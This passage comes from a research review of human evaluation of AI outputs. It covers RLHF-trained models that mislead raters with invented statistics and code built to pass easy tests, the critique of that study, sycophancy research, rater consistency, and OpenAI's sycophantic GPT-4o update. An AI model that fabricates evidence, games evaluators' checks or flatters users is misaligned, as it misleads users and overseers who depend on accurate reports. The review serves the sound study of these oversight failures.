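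Thirty-five people judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and all were native English speakers. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in a practice round. These included readers who agreed blindly with the model and programmers who appeared to have copied verdicts from ChatGPT.

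Readers had three minutes per answer, with the story on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while a programmer could earn up to $9. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
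|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Most of the extra approval was unearned, because the models' true accuracy hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

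About half the answers in the reading task were correct, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong about 50% of the time. The raters' error rate was 58.5%, so they must have approved incorrect answers more often than correct ones, by roughly 17 percentage points. Their sensitivity (d′) had therefore fallen below zero, which greater leniency can't explain.

The raters had not stopped trying either. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. However, the programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for both reading set-ups was 0.003.

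Wen and colleagues also found that raters became more confident in their mistakes, but this is weaker evidence because the payments rewarded claiming certainty. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. With 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. A programmer who was guessing would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

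### How wrong answers won approval

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some defended one option but ended up supporting the other, and others cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to notice. They contained invented statistics, or real passages from the story that seemed to support the wrong answer. One rater approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because the statement and its statistics, which the model had invented, seemed conclusive.

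The programs changed in three ways. They passed the simple tests that raters tended to write. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so raters relied even more on their tests. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In one example, both versions of the model wrote a faulty program for the same problem. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the later one passed only 26.8%. Yet the later program passed every test the rater wrote, while the rater could easily find the fault in the earlier one because it was neatly divided into parts.

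A different choice of tests would probably have exposed the faulty program. If a program passes 26.8% of a large set of tests, the chance that it passes three drawn at random is about 0.268³, or 2%. The rater's tests missed the fault because they were all easy, and adding more easy tests would have helped little. Because raters share this habit of choosing easy tests, training can exploit it.

### What a comparison would have shown

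Wen and colleagues showed raters one model output at a time and asked whether it was correct. These were not pairwise judgments, even though the reading task offered two answers to each question, so the results do not directly measure how often people would choose a wrong output over a better one.

Thurstone's model gives a rough idea. Suppose that raters approve an output when it seems convincing enough, and that training made wrong outputs more convincing without changing how much raters' impressions vary. False approvals of 41.0% before training and 65.1% after it then imply that raters comparing two wrong answers would choose the trained model's about

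Φ([z(0.651) − z(0.410)] / √2) = 67%

of the time. The general reward gives the same figure, and the programs give 63%. A developer who ran such a comparison would see a clear win for the trained model, although every answer on both sides was wrong.

People might do better if one of the two outputs were correct, because they could notice that the arguments contradict each other and return to the story to settle it. But they might instead choose the more polished argument.

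### The dispute over the training

The study's claim about ordinary training is much less secure than its findings about raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

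The model in training saw little of the story either. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut the input to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, the model could earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained models ended up always choosing A or always choosing B.

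They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy slipped.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing story mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The new arguments may still have misled people, because a model could become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, and Chandna and colleagues had no human raters judge the new outputs.

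They also did not rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues thought these limits were unlikely to explain most of the effect on programs.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that real raters cannot check a long text in a few minutes, so a reward model that is not given the story simulates realistic supervision. They had not instructed the language model to deceive people or rewarded it for deception, and they pointed out that shortening long texts is common when computing power is limited.

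The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes, but a rater with the story on screen can still look for a quotation or a name. The reward model could not do even that, because its input did not include the story. The original paper did not mention this omission and presented its method as a standard training pipeline. The experiment could not show how much ordinary training misleads people, so readers who took its results as an estimate of that were mistaken.

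The critique weakens the human results less. Raters had the full text of the story, and the reward model's input has no bearing on whether they judged an answer correctly. Regardless of how the misleading answers arose, screened and paid raters approved many more of them than of the earlier model's wrong answers. This shows that human approval can rise without any improvement in correctness.

Despite their dispute, both teams' experiments suggest that models learn far less misleading behaviour when the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. In the reading task, the smaller rise was partly because the explanations were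 unconvincing, so raters often answered "not sure", which counted as withholding approval.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, which belongs with the evidence from deployed systems.

### Choosing a convincing falsehood over a correction

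Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, provides direct evidence on pairwise choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains. Each was paired with two replies, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued convincingly for the false belief. Five crowdworkers saw each pair and chose the better reply without looking anything up.

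People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model, was to label the claim true, so the scale is only a rough guide to what people find hard.

The test was demanding in one respect, because Sharma and colleagues had told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 versions of each misleading reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This favours replies whose quality the reward model overestimates, as the selection argument predicts. Ordinary models are not told to deceive, but heavy training on human approval also selects for whatever sounds most convincing.

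In another respect the test was easy, because the crowdworkers were not the people who held the false belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered by agreement or annoyed by a correction. The experiment measures how well outsiders resist a persuasive falsehood. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies of people who talked to agreeable models themselves. Those participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and thought them less biased.

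The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human votes, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The correction's lack of detail may explain part of this result, but for the hardest misconceptions the model also scored the sycophantic reply above a full explanation 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's votes, but this helps only on questions where most people would choose the correction. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing it, a majority of five will do so 68% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will choose it only 41% of the time, and a larger panel will do worse.

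### Confidence as a disguise

A wrong answer can benefit from its style even if it does not agree with the rater. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer the same kinds of request in an authoritative, cautious or usual tone. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third judged how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

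Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. That correlation alone does not show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The error marks are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare them with their own estimates, though those estimates are not perfectly neutral, since the researchers knew what they were testing.

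Another result explains why style can still influence raters who are asked a specific question. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong request. Crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on what the user asked. Their general impression that an answer was bad seems to have affected their other ratings. Similarly, a polished hack might make a good overall impression that leads raters to overlook a specific fault.

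Raters saw two answers at a time but judged each one separately. In their overall scores, they gave factual errors much less weight than refusals to answer, so a pairwise vote that asks only which answer is better may well have the same weakness.

### How strong the preference for agreement is

Sycophantic answers that win in an experiment designed to make them convincing may not win often in ordinary votes. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human votes, for 23 features. They then estimated how each feature affected the vote. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning, but no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a reply to win.

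A six-point advantage is a little less than a quarter of a JND, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 545 votes. A reward model can still learn a preference this small if many raters share it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement with users. It examines HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

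The first three rows of the table compare the preferred reply with the rejected one. The last two rows give the gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" for particular kinds of claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
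| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that preference is reasonable, because a good reply should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery.

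The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where real users judge replies to their own messages, is more worrying. A person who wants to hear that a quarrel was someone else's fault may be a poor judge of a reply that says so. Workers for HH-RLHF only imagined being the user, and those for Community Alignment took part in a study of differing values. But the three datasets also contain different people, prompts and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of personal involvement. Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance, since some categories had little more than 100 pairs.

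A developer checking for sycophancy should not rely only on the user who made the claim, because an independent rater with access to the facts has less reason to favour agreement. The developer should also separate valid claims from invalid ones before counting votes, since an average over both can hide a preference for false reassurance.

### Critiques and other aids

If raters miss errors because checking is difficult, another model could do some of the checking. In one approach, a second model writes a critique listing possible faults in the answer, and the rater considers it before giving a verdict. Wen and colleagues mention critiques alongside debates between models, splitting a task into smaller parts and generating test cases. They point out that researchers had seldom tested such aids on errors subtle enough to mislead people, and they cite as the exception a 2022 study by Saunders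 and colleagues of model-written critiques.

More recent evidence suggests caution about aids that give raters more text to read. The checking procedures that Recchia and colleagues tested in 2025, described earlier, brought no overall improvement. A critique is also an argument, and raters who can't check the original answer may be unable to check the critique.

A developer should therefore measure false alarms as well as errors caught. Suppose that raters catch 52% of wrong programs, as Wen and colleagues' programmers did after the model was trained, and wrongly reject 30% of correct ones. The 30% figure and the figures for the two critics below are invented for illustration.

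| | Wrong programs caught | Correct programs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 52% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Critic A | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Critic B | 70% | 47% | 0.6 |

Both critics raise the catch rate by 18 points, but only critic A makes raters better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, while critic B makes them more likely to call any program wrong. If 50 of 1,000 programs are wrong, either critic helps raters catch nine more, but critic A adds about 48 false alarms and critic B about 162. A study would need about 110 judgments of wrong programs in each group to detect the higher catch rate with 80% power, and about 260 judgments of correct programs in each group to tell the two critics apart.

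If developers reward a critic for critiques that raters find helpful, it may learn to sound convincing even when it is wrong, as the model it critiques can. Rewarding the critic for finding planted errors avoids this, provided that developers also penalise it for reporting errors that don't exist.

Some aids give raters evidence they do not have to take on trust. Difficult test cases would have exposed many of the faulty programs, and software that searches the story for each quotation would have revealed the invented ones. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in an earlier study of debates had such a tool. Raters would still have had to check whether genuine quotations were taken out of context, which the software would not have caught.

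Developers might also try to detect deception without raters by probing, which means training a small detector on a model's internal signals. An earlier team's probe scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe, with improvements, on their own trained model, and it did little better than guessing. Aids for raters could fail in the same way, so developers should test them on errors that arose during optimisation as well as on planted errors.

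## Experiments on whether raters' preferences are stable

Most preference votes have no known right answer. Developers can instead check whether different raters choose the same output, and whether one rater makes the same choice again later. Both checks measure reliability, so votes that pass them could still be wrong. If votes fail, it could mean that raters had no real preference to report.

### How often raters agree

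*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of human judgments of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.27. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Agreement was 0.39, and raters disagreed on 24% of pairs.

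Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Answer length contributed to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear requests contributed to about a fifth. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. These disputes matter most for detecting hacks, because some raters may have missed the error or thought it unimportant.

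A reward model's scores can hide such divisions among raters. When raters agreed on a winner, the reward model Skywork gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of winning, on average. When most raters called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%.

Higher agreement figures are easy to find, but they often measure something else. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data, reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of judgments in a sample of 300 pairs. This is a raw percentage, which includes agreement by luck. The usual correction is

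κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two raters each choose the left answer half the time, 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6. If both choose the new model's answer 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by luck alone, and 80% agreement gives a κ slightly below zero.

Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregivers for people with dementia, reports its highest agreement, 0.78, for easier comparisons in which most raters preferred the same response. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI responses, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Raters can reach a correlation this high by agreeing on which answers are terrible and which are excellent, even if they often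 disagree about which of two good ones is better.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers who study language seldom check whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported this kind of agreement. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or inoffensive, twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% agreement between two different workers.

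The researchers chose texts that had divided earlier raters, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers cannot explain the result. People disagreed with each other (33%) only slightly more often than with themselves (26%), so much of the disagreement between them may not reflect different opinions. The same could be true of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to taste, because their analysis did not include repeated judgments by the same person.

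Abercrombie and colleagues suggest looking at how often raters agree with themselves alongside how often they agree with each other. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different views. If they do neither, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. This is sensible, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the labels did not predict either kind of agreement.

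*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test on pairwise judgments of AI answers. People compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, and one of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This gap could be due to chance because the sample was so small. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some people who changed their judgment may not have reversed their preference.

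A repeat rate of 68% may look low, but Thurstone's model predicts something similar for ordinary preferences, because impressions vary from one look to the next. If a rater has a probability p of choosing the better output each time, the probability of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

The table assumes that there are no ties and that the rater does not remember the first choice.

| Difference between outputs | Chooses the better one | Makes the same choice twice |
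|---|---|---|
| 0.25 JND | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 JND | 63% | 53% |
| 1 JND | 75% | 63% |
| 2 JND | 91% | 84% |

By this formula, a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a difference of about 1.25 JND. When two outputs are only a quarter of a JND apart, raters' choices will look random, but about 435 independent votes would probably show which output they prefer. A low repeat rate on close pairs is therefore weak evidence that raters have no preference.

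A high repeat rate can be just as misleading if the measure is lenient. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, but random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. A forced choice between two answers also has no such margin, so a small change in a rater's impression can reverse a close decision.

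### Explaining a choice they never made

A more extreme test of stability is to tell people that they chose the option they rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice this "choice blindness". In the original experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of cases.

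*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this to votes on AI answers. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After ten of the votes, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected. The pages did not show the other answer or whether the person had picked A or B.

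People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. In one case, a person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

AI models sorted the 200 explanations by content, followed by a manual check.

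| What the person wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that raters form their preferences while answering, influenced by the page in front of them, rather than simply reporting settled views. The experiment's best evidence for this is the 42 explanations that fitted the rejected answer. The other missed swaps can be explained in more ordinary ways.

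Poor memory is one possible reason people fail to notice changes to their own ratings. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points out of ten. People noticed 40.5% of the changes. Asked later for their original ratings, they recalled them exactly in 52% of cases where they had noticed the change and 43% where they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the false rating as their own in only about 3% of cases.

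Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, especially since less than a second passed between the vote and the new page in Wu's experiment. But remembering a number is different from remembering which of two similar paragraphs you preferred. Someone who had only skimmed both answers might have had little to remember.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 41 people choose between photographs and swapping eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Once told about the swaps, they correctly identified 83% of those they had let pass and rarely mistook a genuine choice for a swap. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise.

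Nine of the ten people who never objected said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had made a mistake. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for the idea that people miss swaps because they tend to go along with social expectations. But even people without that tendency could assume that a computer had recorded their click correctly.

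Some people in Wu's experiment probably also noticed swaps without saying so, because nine who had objected to none described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The share who noticed but said nothing may have been smaller than in the photograph experiment, however, because photographs are easier to recognise than paragraphs.

The page design also made swaps hard to challenge, because raters saw a plain statement of what they had done but no second answer to check it against. To object, they had to trust their memory over that statement. Wu acknowledges that professional labelling sites often keep both answers on screen, which would probably make a swap much easier to notice.

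A rater may choose an answer because it is correct, stop thinking about it, and then accept a false record of the choice, so missing a swap does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. A missed swap also does not spoil the data in ordinary work, where the site saves the first click and nothing changes it afterwards. Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether raters miss a swap or notice it and say nothing, but this matters only if something actually switches the votes.

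Evidence that swaps change later choices would better support Wu's view. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which people came to like the rejected option more after seeing it presented as their choice.

The experiment gives developers a reason to be careful with written explanations, because people can produce a fluent reason for a vote they did not cast. A reason written after a vote may not be what decided it. Asking raters to mark specific faults before they vote, while both outputs are on screen, should give better evidence.

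### Training on swapped labels

Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on each version.

The first measure was the reward margin, the average score of the answers people chose minus the average score of those they rejected. It halved with an estimated 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The second measure was accuracy, or how often the chosen answer scored higher on 8,552 untouched test pairs. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

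The Bradley–Terry model explains how both can be true. If an answer used to win a share p of votes and a share s of labels is then swapped at random, it now wins

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If 16.3% of labels are swapped, an answer that would have won 90% of votes wins 77%. The score difference that matches those odds falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the better answer still has the higher score. Some of the reduction in a reward model's margin is therefore the correct result of training on noisier votes, and a smaller margin does not by itself mean that the model's rankings are wrong.

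Other measures are more concerning. DeBERTa trained with 30% of labels swapped ranked the two answers differently from the version trained on the original labels in 20% of test pairs. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Noisier labels seem to have made the model rely more on length, which a system in training can easily exploit.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Swapping half the labels leaves them with no information, so the model trained on them unsurprisingly picked answers no better than random ones. But its own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

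Which labels were wrong mattered a great deal. DeBERTa changed its preference on 23% of test pairs when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, and on 40% when Wu swapped those on the 30% with the smallest margins. The latter was nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%).

Subtle hacks tend to produce close calls like these. Raters who guess on close pairs get about half of them right, but this experiment reversed every close label in its target group. It is therefore a better model of a hack that fools most raters than of raters who are unsure. Collecting more votes per pair would average out random guesses, but it would not correct a mistake that most raters share.

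The amount of noise in real votes is hard to estimate. An earlier comparison found that researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's raters about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the published labels 56.1% of the time. Wu infers from the first figure that 10–15% of labels are wrong. That seems low, because if two people make independent mistakes equally often and agree 63% of the time, each must be wrong about 24% of the time. But some of the disagreement is presumably a difference in taste, where neither person is wrong.

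### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should check for such answers before combining votes. They divide responses into four types. The examples here are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot answer on different occasions, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations.

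| Type | What the rater does | Example | Test result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Answers change when the same item comes up later |
| Constructed preference | Forms an opinion from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Answers change when the wording changes but the meaning does not |
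| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or pays too little attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Answers change when the order changes |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Answers stay similar in all these tests |

Another test checks whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value, such as privacy, are consistent with each other. None of these tests can detect when raters consistently understand a word differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet each may still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or comparisons between groups of raters to find such differences.

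The researchers applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares can't be generalised to ordinary ratings, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' own judgment of what people could have a preference about. Someone may be sure that "Hi there!" is a fine reply to a greeting but not know what score to give it. Scores and choices can also disagree, so the same person might have been more consistent when comparing that reply with a rude one.

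To examine whether rewording a request changes people's ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common such inconsistency is.

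### Removing inconsistent raters

In the paper, removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages.

However, "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied between different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's scores. They did not use repeated ratings for this analysis. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones therefore counts as more inconsistent than one who gives nearly everything on the theme 95. Scores close to the top of a scale also have little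 room to vary, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

Removing either the more consistent or the less consistent raters from a panel can reverse close verdicts. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests compared with using everyone, and using only the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. These results show that harm labels depend heavily on who is on the panel, but they don't show that filtering raters by consistency makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

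### Where preferences are likely to be stable

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons, especially between answers of clearly different quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or offensive. They did not test whether preferences are more stable when quality clearly differs, but the idea fits Thurstone's model and the direction of the three-day repeat test. It would make human judgments much more useful for detecting obvious flaws, such as extra limbs or gibberish, than for detecting hacks that leave two outputs looking almost equally good.

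The tests need not add much work for raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats and a true repeat rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. This is precise enough to raise suspicion about a rater who clicks at random, but not to rank competent raters.

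For hack detection, the repeated items should include both easy and close pairs. Reversals are normal on close pairs, but a rater who reverses an easy choice may be careless. Some repeats should also have known answers, because a rater can make the same mistake twice.

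## Evidence from systems trained and ranked on human votes

Most human votes on AI outputs come from people using a product or a public website, not from experiments. Nobody trains these raters or repeats their questions, and they often ask about things they do not know. Companies still use their votes to train models and decide which to release, and some of the results are public.

### The GPT-4o update

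On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

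A modest change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer ends up 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to encourage flattery. A useful signal can therefore do harm when it takes weight from another.

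Most of OpenAI's checks before release gave good results. The model did well on the standard tests, including most tests of its behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test. Such a test gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI usually judges the results by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The warning came from expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

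The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and users in the test then approve of it more. They could see the flattery but had no reason to report it as a fault. Its harm may also appear only after users have rated the answer. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

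Human judgment also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback for two days after the release before deciding to act. People could evidently recognise sycophancy, even though it had not shown up in the average ratings from the A/B test.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns like the testers', even when A/B tests look good. That policy would have prevented the April release, but one case cannot show how reliable such concerns are. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. To measure the testers' sensitivity, OpenAI would have to record their verdicts on every update, including the good ones.

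### The two versions of Llama 4

Arena's text leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes alone. Visitors vote on answers to their own requests, and Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each model a score on an Elo-like scale.

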